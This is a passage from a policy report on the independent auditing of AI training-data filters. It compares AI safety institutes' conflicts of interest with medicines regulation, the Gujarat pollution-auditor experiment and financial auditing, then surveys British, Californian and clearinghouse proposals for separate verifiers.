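Two governments' findings can also be less independent if they use the same contractor. SecureBio describes its European work as its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the American centre. If the US and the EU both used its tests and passed the same model, both might have missed whatever SecureBio overlooked. Governments could reduce this risk by exchanging results but using separate test questions written by different people.

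The joint exercises needed only a model, but a filter audit would need more. The AI Office is best placed to ask for more because it has legal powers and took no part in the 2025 filtering study. It could also give AISI a second opinion on a particular filter, if the law and the developer allowed the two to share what they had seen.

| Place | Who develops methods | Who tests or evaluates | Who can compel developers of general-purpose models |
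|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, Joint Research Centre, contractors and panel | AI Office, contractors and appointed experts | AI Office |
| Singapore | University institute and a government agency | Institute in joint exercises, private firms in the 2025 pilot | Nobody under these voluntary arrangements |
| France | Mainly Inria | Mainly LNE and ANSSI | AI Office |
| South Korea | Institute within a state research body | The same institute | Science ministry |
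| Japan | Institute within a state agency | Institute, and companies using its guides | Nobody with power to fine under the 2025 AI law |
| Canada | CIFAR and the National Research Council | Institute, mainly in joint exercises | Not the institute |
| Australia | Institute within the industry department | The same institute | Existing regulators, within their own fields |

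## What medicines regulation and auditing show about checkers who help those they check

AISI has tested too few models for its reports to show whether it is lenient with its partners. Medicines regulators and auditors have faced similar conflicts of interest for longer, and researchers have measured some of the effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) advises companies on how to run trials of new medicines and later judges the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution, and researchers tested what happened when some factories could no longer choose their own. American law restricts what other services financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit.

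### The European Medicines Agency as adviser and judge

A company that wants EU-wide authorisation for a new medicine applies to the EMA. The agency's committee on human medicines assesses the trial results and recommends whether the European Commission should authorise the medicine. Before applying, the company can ask the agency for scientific advice, for example on what outcome a trial should measure, what to compare the medicine with and how to analyse the results. About two-thirds of medicines that reach the application stage have received such advice, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in strategic inquiry OI/7/2017/KR* (2019).

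The process has four main steps:

1. The agency's advice group, the Scientific Advice Working Party, appoints two of its members as coordinators. Each picks a team of experts, and the teams report on the company's questions.
2. The working party drafts the advice and the committee adopts it.
3. When the company applies for authorisation, the committee appoints two rapporteurs. Each leads a separate assessment of the trial data.
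4. The committee discusses the assessments and votes.

The advice doesn't bind the company or the agency. But it reflects the standards of evidence that the committee will apply later, as Regnström (2017) told small companies in *Scientific advice and its impact on marketing authorisation application reviews*, a talk from the agency's advice office. He also encouraged them to use the advice procedure to "establish a relationship" with regulators. The agency charges for the advice, with reductions for small companies and some kinds of medicine.

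Most of the EMA's advice to companies is about how to show that a medicine is safe and works, though they can also ask about manufacturing. AISI would be doing something similar if it told a developer which records and document samples to keep for a later filter audit. AISI went further with filtering and helped design and test the safeguard itself. An agency that had helped invent a medicine would have a larger stake in the trial results than one that had only commented on the trial.

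The EMA also has a procedure for judging new research methods, which is closer to the filtering case. A company or research group might propose using a biomarker, a biological measurement such as the level of a chemical in spinal fluid, to select patients for trials. It submits its data, and the agency gives an opinion on whether the method is acceptable for that use. The agency had handled 117 requests under this procedure by November 2017, nine years after the procedure began, though some were only for advice on developing a method further. The inventors of a filtering method could submit their evidence to an institute in the same way. AISI would be poorly placed to judge the method in *Deep Ignorance*, but an institute that took no part in the study could.

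### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2017 Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigated EU institutions, opened an inquiry into whether the EMA's advice could influence its later judgements. The agency initially resisted, and its director, Guido Rasi, wrote that "no single person has the final say on a medicine's approval" (Mezher, 2019, *EMA to Implement Ombudsman’s Recommendations on Avoiding Bias*).

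The agency already kept its own staff who took part in advice from working on the later evaluation, but it did not apply the same rule to the outside experts who led the work. About a fifth of the working party's members also sat on the committee. In roughly 10% of evaluations in 2017 and 2018, one of the two rapporteurs had also been a coordinator. The agency found one case each year in which both had advised on the same medicine.

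The agency argued that experts in some fields were so scarce that barring advisers from evaluation could harm public health. Nearly all the national authorities and industry representatives who responded to O'Reilly's consultation thought the existing safeguards were adequate, and some added that using the same experts made assessments more consistent. Many civil society groups and academics disagreed, arguing that experts might feel bound by their earlier advice and fear for their reputations if they changed their minds.

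The European Patients' Forum (EPF) took a middle position. It wanted separate experts for each role in principle, but thought insisting on this could harm both advice and evaluation, particularly for rare diseases and advanced therapies. The medical journal Prescrire objected to the advice itself, arguing in *EMA's opaque advice to drug companies* (2018) that a public agency should set trial standards through detailed public guidelines, not confidential advice to individual companies. Public guidelines would reduce private contact between company and regulator, and outsiders could criticise them. But the people who wrote the guidelines might still be reluctant to admit mistakes in them.

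O'Reilly closed the inquiry in July 2019 without identifying any medicine that the agency had approved because of its earlier advice. She was concerned about a risk of bias and about how the arrangement looked, which roughly match the accountants' independence of mind and independence in appearance. She thought someone who had given specific advice would naturally be reluctant to take a different view later. She also thought a committee vote did not remove the risk, because the coordinators and rapporteurs write the drafts that the other experts discuss and so can strongly influence the debate.

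She made five suggestions:

- The agency should separate advisers from evaluators of the same medicine as far as possible.
- The committee should consider whether a candidate advised on the medicine before appointing them as a rapporteur.
- If the agency has no choice but to appoint a leading adviser, it should record the reasons and publish them.
- At least one of the two rapporteurs should have had no prominent part in the advice.
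- The agency should publish a log of its contacts with the company before the application, including the names of the experts.

EMA responded that her recommendations were in line with its existing efforts to be more open. In November 2019 Rasi said the agency would keep a record of leading advisers, consult it when choosing rapporteurs and name the coordinators in a published log. He kept the exception for scarce expertise, but said that at least one rapporteur should be new to the medicine. The log becomes public only once companies can sell the medicine in Europe, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman inquiry strengthens transparency and objectivity of EMA's assessment of new medicines* (2019). The delay protects commercial secrets, but it means outsiders can't use the log to object to a rapporteur before the decision.

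A reform of EU medicines law may take the separation further. The new framework separates the agency's advice more clearly from its assessments, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *European Commission and Parliament reach landmark political agreement*. The compromise text came out in March 2026, and in May the law firm Sidley expected it to become law soon (*EU Pharma Package*, 2026).

AISI could copy the rule about rapporteurs by having two people lead each filter audit, at least one of whom had no part in its filtering research. Most of its technical staff did not co-author either of its filtering studies, although few of them may know enough about pretraining to lead an audit. Using different people would also achieve less at AISI than at the EMA, which draws rapporteurs from national authorities across Europe. AISI's auditors would still be judging their colleagues' work, which is also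 a form of self-review.

### Whether advised medicines do better

Companies that follow the EMA's advice win approval much more often than companies that don't. Hofer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of scientific advice from the European Medicines Agency*, examined 232 applications from 2008 to 2012. The team worked for the agency (Mezher, 2015, *EMA Says Complying With its Scientific Advice Raises Likelihood of Approval*), so the agency was reviewing its own advice.

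Simply receiving advice made little difference. The committee backed 106 of the 143 applications that had received relevant advice (74%) and 62 of the other 89 (70%). The gap has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance could easily explain it.

The team found a larger difference when it looked at whether companies had followed the advice. It could judge this for 118 applications, based on the choice of main outcome, comparison treatment and statistical methods.

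| Trial plan when the company asked for advice | Followed the advice? | Applications | Committee in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Yes | 38 | 32 (84%) |
| Acceptable | No | 1 | 1 |
| Not acceptable | Yes | 50 | 43 (86%) |
| Not acceptable | No | 29 | 12 (41%) |

Companies that corrected a poor plan did about as well as those that had started with a good one. Good advice could explain this, but so could evaluators' reluctance to reject a trial that their colleagues had approved.

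Suppose 100 companies, each with one medicine, follow the agency's advice, and 85 of the medicines are safe and effective. Strict evaluators approve those 85 and reject the rest. In another case, only 70 of the medicines are safe and effective, but lenient evaluators approve them and 15 others. The approval rate is 85% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to follow the medicines after approval, when about 18% of those approved by the lenient evaluators (15 of 85) should prove unsafe or ineffective.

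A third explanation is that the advice told companies which standard the committee would apply. A company that meets an announced standard will tend to pass, even if the standard is poor. If the agency accepted a blood test as the main outcome of a trial, and the test didn't predict whether patients got better, a company could follow the advice, run an honest trial and get an ineffective medicine approved. A filter audit could go wrong in the same way if the filter and the audit used the same definition of hazardous text.

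The companies also differed in size. In an earlier analysis of applications decided between 2004 and 2007, larger companies had about three times the odds of success. Regnström notes that they also asked for advice more often and followed it more closely. Following the advice was still associated with success after adjustment for other factors, but the size of the association was very uncertain. Before that adjustment, companies that complied had about 15 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 2 to 111). The figures from Hofer's team give a ratio of roughly 7.

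The assessors' objections are another sign that the companies differed. Applications that had followed the advice on trial design faced an average of 5.2 major objections, compared with 9.6 for those that hadn't. But more than half of that gap came from objections about manufacturing quality and laboratory or animal studies, which the three measures of compliance did not cover. Companies that followed advice on their trials were probably more careful in general, or had also followed advice on those other subjects. Assessors could also have produced this pattern by being lenient towards cooperative companies.

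Timing also mattered among companies that didn't follow the advice. Of those that asked for it before their main trials, 11 of 20 still succeeded, compared with 2 of 10 that asked during the trials. These numbers are small. A company that asks late may be unable to change a trial already under way, so its failure to comply could reflect poor planning. Even a strict evaluator who had never seen the advice might then reject the application.

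A more direct test of leniency would compare approval rates for medicines whose rapporteurs had advised the company with rates for those whose rapporteurs had not. The figures from Hofer and colleagues don't include that comparison, and it would be hard to do well. If 10% of the 232 applications had a rapporteur who had advised the company, that group would contain about 23 applications. With approval rates near 75%, the two groups would have to differ by about 19 percentage points before researchers could confidently rule out chance. The agency would also tend to use the same expert for both roles in fields where experts are scarce, and medicines in those fields may be harder to approve for other reasons. The EMA case therefore shows how a regulator can separate the roles, but not how much bias this removed.

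### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides stronger evidence about auditors' incentives, from a two-year randomised experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Since 1996 the state has required certain factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

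The system had several formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three consecutive years, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the measurements for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Most of the sampled factories were textile plants, so auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

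The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers chose an auditor for the factory at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings during unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

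Towards the end of the second year, the team also repeated readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of airborne-particle readings as above the legal limit, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeated readings fell in that range.

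Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. For airborne particles, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% when the readings were repeated.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The new system therefore didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors. Whether an auditor told the truth depended heavily on who chose it, who paid it and whether anyone checked its work.

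About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. A few factories under the old system with extremely high readings account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above them.

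The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. This suggests the payments helped, but the researchers could only compare results over time because they introduced the payments for all the factories under the new system at once. They also thought the changes depended on one another. Repeat checks, for example, give an auditor little reason to be accurate if a reputation for leniency still brings in customers.

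### What the experiment implies for an institute

The Gujarat auditors' main conflict of interest was that the factories paid them, whereas AISI takes no fees from the companies it tests. The experiment therefore applies more directly to a private auditor that a developer hires to check its filter. But a developer that can refuse an institute access to its next model has some of the power that the factories had when they chose their auditors, since in both cases an assessor who reports bad news may lose future work. Nobody has measured whether depending on access biases an institute as much as payment biased these auditors, though the bias should be less severe because the institute's staff receive public salaries.

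If auditors were assigned from outside, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the developer would no longer choose its auditor. This would need a law or a binding agreement, because otherwise the developer could decline the auditor it was assigned. Paying from a central fund would add little at AISI, since the government already pays for its tests.

An institute could introduce repeat checks more easily. If AISI audited a filter, a second team could relabel a random 20% of the documents AISI had examined. A stored corpus doesn't change, so the comparison would be cleaner than in Gujarat, where pollution could vary between the two visits. The second team would still need different materials from the first to detect a fault in the procedure. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so they could detect false or careless readings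 but not a fault in the procedure.

The factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits had their water or electricity cut off at least once. If AISI reported that a developer's filter had failed, the developer could ignore the report unless customers or ministers put pressure on it. The European AI Office is in a stronger position because it can order changes and impose fines.

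The experiment also didn't test self-review. The reform made auditors more willing to report bad news about a client, but they might be less willing to report that their own advice had failed. Gujarat's auditors recommended ways to control pollution as part of the audit under both systems. The researchers also reassigned auditors at the start of each year, so an auditor under the new system would often have had no earlier advice to defend at its new factory.

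### Auditors who sell other services

An accounting firm that audits a company may also advise it on taxes or design its computer systems. If the firm reports a serious error, it risks losing its consulting fees as well as the audit. If the error is in a system the firm designed, it also has to report its own mistake. Psychologists and economists who study auditing have argued that the problem goes beyond deliberate dishonesty. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, though, the same firms became much more truthful when their incentives changed, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic about commercial ties.

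The usual argument for these services is that the firm learns more about the company and may find errors that a stranger would miss. Whether this outweighs the conflict of interest is disputed, and simple comparisons can't settle it, because companies that buy a lot of advice may be more complicated than others, or already in trouble, and would then make more errors whoever audited them.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. In an invented example, 1,000 companies buy other services from their auditor and 1,000 don't, and each group contains 100 companies with serious errors in their accounts. The auditors who sell nothing else find 80 of the errors, and the others find only 60. A researcher who counts the errors that auditors report will conclude that the companies buying other services have better accounts. A researcher who counts the errors that come to light later will find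 40 among the companies buying other services and 20 among the rest, and will conclude that the first group's audits were worse. A stronger study would follow companies that had to stop buying other services from their auditor because the law changed, and compare them with similar companies that had never bought any.

Studies of credit ratings come closer to isolating the influence of money. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Because both agencies rated the same companies, differences between companies can't explain the gap as easily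 as in the comparison of audits.

Another 2011 study, by Griffin and Tang, compared two teams within a single agency. The internal surveillance team judged certain bundles of loans more accurately than the team that ran the ratings business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. This supports the idea that separation within one organisation can improve judgement, as it might if AISI kept the staff who work most closely with its research partners off an audit. It also shows the limits of internal separation, because a more accurate team helps outsiders only if the organisation acts on its findings.

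In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the public companies they audit. It also put those auditors under a non-profit overseer that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, adopted further rules on restricting and disclosing such services. The Dodd-Frank Act later limited the services of rating agencies. These laws show that legislators took the conflict of interest seriously, but they don't show how often selling other services had compromised an audit.

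Congress left the basic arrangement in place. Three former chairmen of the commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but the final act didn't require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform enacted in any country that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

Applied to AI, the American rule would stop an institute from auditing any developer it does joint research with or whose safeguards it helps design. The rule works in accounting because a firm can advise one company and audit another, with thousands to choose from, but AISI has few frontier developers to work with. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are research partners, and a stricter version that also covered donors would exclude OpenAI and Microsoft. AISI would have to give up most of its partnerships or most of the audits.

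The rule would also not cover the conflict that arose from the 2025 filtering study, because it applies only to relationships between organisations. A developer could adopt the published method without becoming AISI's partner, and the rule would still let AISI audit the developer's filter.

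## Proposals to give verification to a body separate from the institutes

Another way to avoid self-review is to have a separate body do the checking. On 18 November 2026 a committee of British MPs called for an AI regulator separate from AISI, and the governor of California published an expert panel's plan for licensed private auditors. Both plans cover AI safety in general, but either could determine who checks a data filter and what the checker can see.

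### A British regulator separate from AISI

The British proposal came from Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which took up the subject partly because AISI had trouble getting access to new models. On 22 September the committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing. It planned to ask, among other things, whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). In its letters, the committee also asked about AISI's access to models and training data, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

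At the hearing on 13 October, Liam Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that safety rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. When the committee asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a binding legal framework, he said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

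Byrne told Wired that he wanted the session to show that voluntary self-regulation couldn't be trusted, so he had reached a view before hearing the evidence. The officials' evidence still supported him. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said that the institute doesn't certify, approve or reject models, and can't stop a company from releasing a model that the institute considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, to which AISI now reports, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

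Anthropic and OpenAI promised to act if AISI or the intelligence services gave them evidence of danger, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Both added that they don't always control models that other companies host. The promise would help little with a filter audit, because AISI would need the company's records before it could find evidence that a filter had failed.

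In its November report, the committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the law would let the new regulator:

- order outside checks of what developers claim about safety
- stop dangerous training runs and tests for a time
- hold back a new model or ban it altogether
- shut down a service whose risks nobody can control

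Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A major change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements.

This plan separates AISI from enforcement more clearly than from verification. The regulator could order a check without carrying it out itself, and AISI would be an obvious candidate because it has the experts. The committee also hopes that Britain will export AI assurance, which suggests a large role for private firms. If the regulator asked AISI to check a filter like the one in the 2025 study, AISI would still be reviewing its own work. Parliament could prevent this by barring anyone who helped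 develop a safeguard from judging it.

The bill would also have to define "meaningful access". Access to the model alone would not be enough for a filter audit. The committee asked about training data in September, but SCL doesn't mention training data among the recommendations. If the law defined access as access to models only, a developer could comply and still withhold its training data.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats irreversible release as a separate problem, because nobody can reliably recall a widely copied model. A regulator could suspend an online service, but not the copies on people's own computers. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers' open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

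A filter audit of an open-weight model should therefore take place before release, and preferably before training. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation in the 2025 study, so a developer that found a bad filter before training could redo the filtering with little extra computation, but one that found it afterwards would have to train the model again. The committee wants safeguards to apply during development, which would allow an early check. The auditor would still have to return later to confirm that the developer had trained on the approved corpus.

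### Other British plans and the government's position

In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, proposed a single independent oversight body for AI. It would set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. It would be independent of AISI's research, but it would enforce rules it had written itself, as the European AI Office does. Because of its concern with human rights, it might also check whether a filter had wrongly removed political or historical text, which a security institute could easily overlook.

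The campaign group ControlAI has argued for the opposite approach, turning AISI itself into the regulator. That would keep the experts together and could give them a legal right to the access they now negotiate. But AISI would then develop safeguards, test them and enforce rules about them, which would worsen the problem of it reviewing its own work.

The British government has moved slowly. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, according to Hansard. A medical device regulator, for example, would examine a finished product that contained a model, and would have little reason to inspect the training text that another company had filtered months earlier.

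By 23 September Narayan (2026) had assured Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". After the October hearing, Byrne said officials had admitted that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

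At the end of November, Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and four principles for an international agreement. One principle, according to 10 Downing Street, is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. This is close to what the MPs wanted, but AISI would carry out the independent evaluation that Burnham offered developers.

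### California's licensed auditors

California plans to rely on private auditors. One new law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. Another, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state already had a transparency law for the largest developers. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out that law will affect AI governance around the world.

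Newsom's four-person panel goes further, recommending that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. California would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those without enough independence or technical expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature would have to pass new laws to adopt many of these recommendations.

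The panel also suggests that California consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them. METR also receives computing credits from developers, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, while groups without such relationships often can't get full access to models and training data.

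A licence would let the state punish an auditor that gave in to this pressure, but only if the state found out. Assigning auditors would address the pressure earlier, by stopping developers from choosing their own. Assignment was also one of the changes that together made auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

Companies would still pay the auditors. The panel proposes a surcharge on the fees to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. If CalCompute gave auditors enough computing power for relearning tests, they would need fewer credits from the companies whose models they test.

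A rule against financial ties to developers wouldn't stop auditors from reviewing methods they helped design. EleutherAI, for example, could register as an auditor and might have no tie to the company whose filter it examined, but it contributed more to the design of the 2025 filter than AISI did. To prevent such self-review, California's independence standards would have to cover authorship of methods as well as financial ties.

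Private auditors may also lack the classified information needed to define hazardous text. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues that safety evaluators must consult the intelligence agencies and others with such information. It describes private verification organisations and vetting through the American centre as two of the best ways to organise the checks. A filter audit could combine the two, with government specialists defining hazardous text and a licensed auditor testing the filter against that definition.

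### How deep an audit goes

Licensing only determines who may audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to address how much the auditor sees. The first is a time-limited audit of a system, and the fourth is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

At the first level, a filter auditor could do little more than test whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge. At the second, the auditor would have access to samples of training data and could start to measure what the filter missed. The auditor must draw the sample, because a developer could choose clean documents. The sample may also have to include hundreds of thousands of documents, because hazardous ones are rare.

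If the logs might be falsified, an auditor would need something close to the fourth level to confirm that the developer trained on the filtered corpus. Customers would therefore learn very little from a developer's claim that its filter was "audited" unless the developer also stated the level.

The levels don't determine who hires the auditor, because a regulator, a state or a customer could order an audit at any level. They also don't create a legal right of access.

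### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit and oversee private auditing firms and assign them to audits, so that developers no longer choose their own auditors. Companies that opt in would pay fees to fund the system.

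Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they expect agencies to become less able to provide neutral technical oversight. But the government would also directly oversee the clearinghouse, so an administration that wanted to protect a company might pressure the people who accredit and assign its auditors.

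Another weakness is that membership is voluntary. If five developers each paid a fifth of the clearinghouse's budget and two left after unfavorable audits, it would lose 40% of its income. Its staff could foresee this and feel pressure to be less strict. A compulsory fee would remove that pressure. Even with voluntary membership, leaving would probably attract more attention than quietly not rehiring an auditor.

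Random assignment could still let a firm audit a method it helped develop. If eight firms could audit a filter and two had helped develop the method, a random draw would pick one of those two in a quarter of audits. The clearinghouse could exclude them and draw from the other six. But if only three firms had the expertise, excluding two would leave one, and the developer would know in advance which firm would do the audit.

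| | British committee's regulator | California, with the panel's changes | Assurance levels | Clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the verifier? | Unsettled | The company, or possibly the state | Depends on who orders the audit | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays? | Unsettled | The company | Depends on who orders the audit | Companies that opt in |
| Who can compel access? | The regulator | The state, if it makes testing mandatory | Nobody without a law or contract | Nobody, if a company stays out |
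| May a co-developer assess the method? | Unsettled | Depends on the independence standards | Depends on who orders the audit | Depends on the rules for assignment |
| Could the verifier open a training corpus? | If "meaningful access" includes it | If testing during training includes it | Samples, from the second level | If the terms of joining include it |

### The case against separation

The most practical objection to a separate body is that expertise is scarce. As an invented example, suppose an expert team that helped develop a method can detect 90% of faulty filters but plays down a third of those it finds, so it correctly reports 60%. A new, fully independent team that detects only 60% and reports them all does no better. Independence therefore improves an audit only if it reduces bias by more than it reduces skill.

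The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that licensing private verifiers would attract investment and talent to a field in which a few small groups depend on whatever access they can negotiate. This may well happen over several years, but at first the new firms would probably hire from the institutes, the developers and those same small groups.

A new regulator separate from AISI would still have AISI's conflict of interest if it hired several of the filtering study's authors and put them in charge of filter audits. This could happen because the people who know a method best can change employers. Geoffrey Irving advised on the study while at AISI, but when he appeared before Byrne's committee in October, he was chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption,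 safety and governance* (2026).

A second objection is that separation would give more people access to sensitive material. If AISI tested the model and another body inspected the corpus, the developer would have to trust both. Copying the documents a filter removed is especially dangerous, because attackers could use them as a ready-made dataset to teach the model what it lacks. O'Brien's team thought the difficulty of collecting such text would hold attackers back, but a leak from an auditor would remove that difficulty.

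If each site that held the documents had a 1% chance of a leak every year, two sites would have a nearly 2% chance of at least one leak. The bodies could avoid a second copy by sharing one secure site or by working on the developer's premises. They would then depend on the same security staff, but each could still draw its own sample and reach its own conclusion.

The new body might also rely on the institute's methods. Under the British committee's plan, AISI would give ministers the evidence for deciding which risks are acceptable. If AISI advised them that filtering works, and they made it a legal requirement, the regulator would check only whether companies had filtered properly. Nobody would be responsible for checking whether AISI was right. The committee does say that companies, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits, on what evidence and with what right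 of challenge. For that right to be useful, ministers would have to publish enough of AISI's evidence for other researchers to test it.

These objections are weakest for checking whether the developer ran its filter on the right corpus, because comparing hashes and logs takes little knowledge of biology, doesn't require a copy of the removed documents and hardly relies on AISI's research. But moving this check to a separate body would do little to reduce bias, since AISI has no particular reason to be lenient about a company's logs. Someone who helped develop the filtering method has the most reason to be lenient when measuring its recall, but that work is harder to move because it requires rare expertise and dangerous documents.

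### Remedies inside one institute

An institute could reduce self-review without a new law. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) called for stronger governance and transparency in AISI and its parent department to help prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its overseers.

AISI could start by separating the teams. Its filtering researchers would give the auditors a list of suspected weaknesses and then take no part in the verdict. The lead auditor would also need a different manager from the filtering team's, because a shared research director could soften an audit even without having worked on filtering. An outside board with the power to publish the auditors' original conclusions would make such interference harder.

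Declaring interests would take little effort. Every auditor could state in writing whether they have helped to design, test or publish any method on which the audit relies, and AISI would publish the answers with the report. Readers would then know about any conflict, but the conflict would remain. In her letter about ARIA's chair, Chi Onwurah of the House of Commons asked whether some conflicts are too serious even for recusal. It is probably enough for an ordinary co-author to stay out of the verdict. If the head of the institute had built its reputation on filtering, another organisation should lead the audit.

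Another problem is that a filter and its audit may share materials. Testing the filter on undisclosed documents from outside WMDP would address this. If the filter's true recall on such documents were about 80%, auditors would need roughly 700 of them to estimate it to within 3 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Those documents may stop being secret once the auditors use them, because a developer that runs its filter on its own computers can keep copies and train the next version of the filter on them. AISI could write a new set for every audit, but that would be expensive, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Instead, AISI could ask the developer to hand over the filter and run it on a government computer. The classifier in the 2025 study was a small model, and a filter of that size would be much easier to hand over than a corpus.

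Before the audit, outside reviewers could check the plan for kinds of hazardous text missing from the test documents. Afterwards, they could relabel some of the documents without seeing AISI's labels. A reviewer who read only the final report would see what the auditors had chosen to include, and could easily miss a category of text that nobody had tested.
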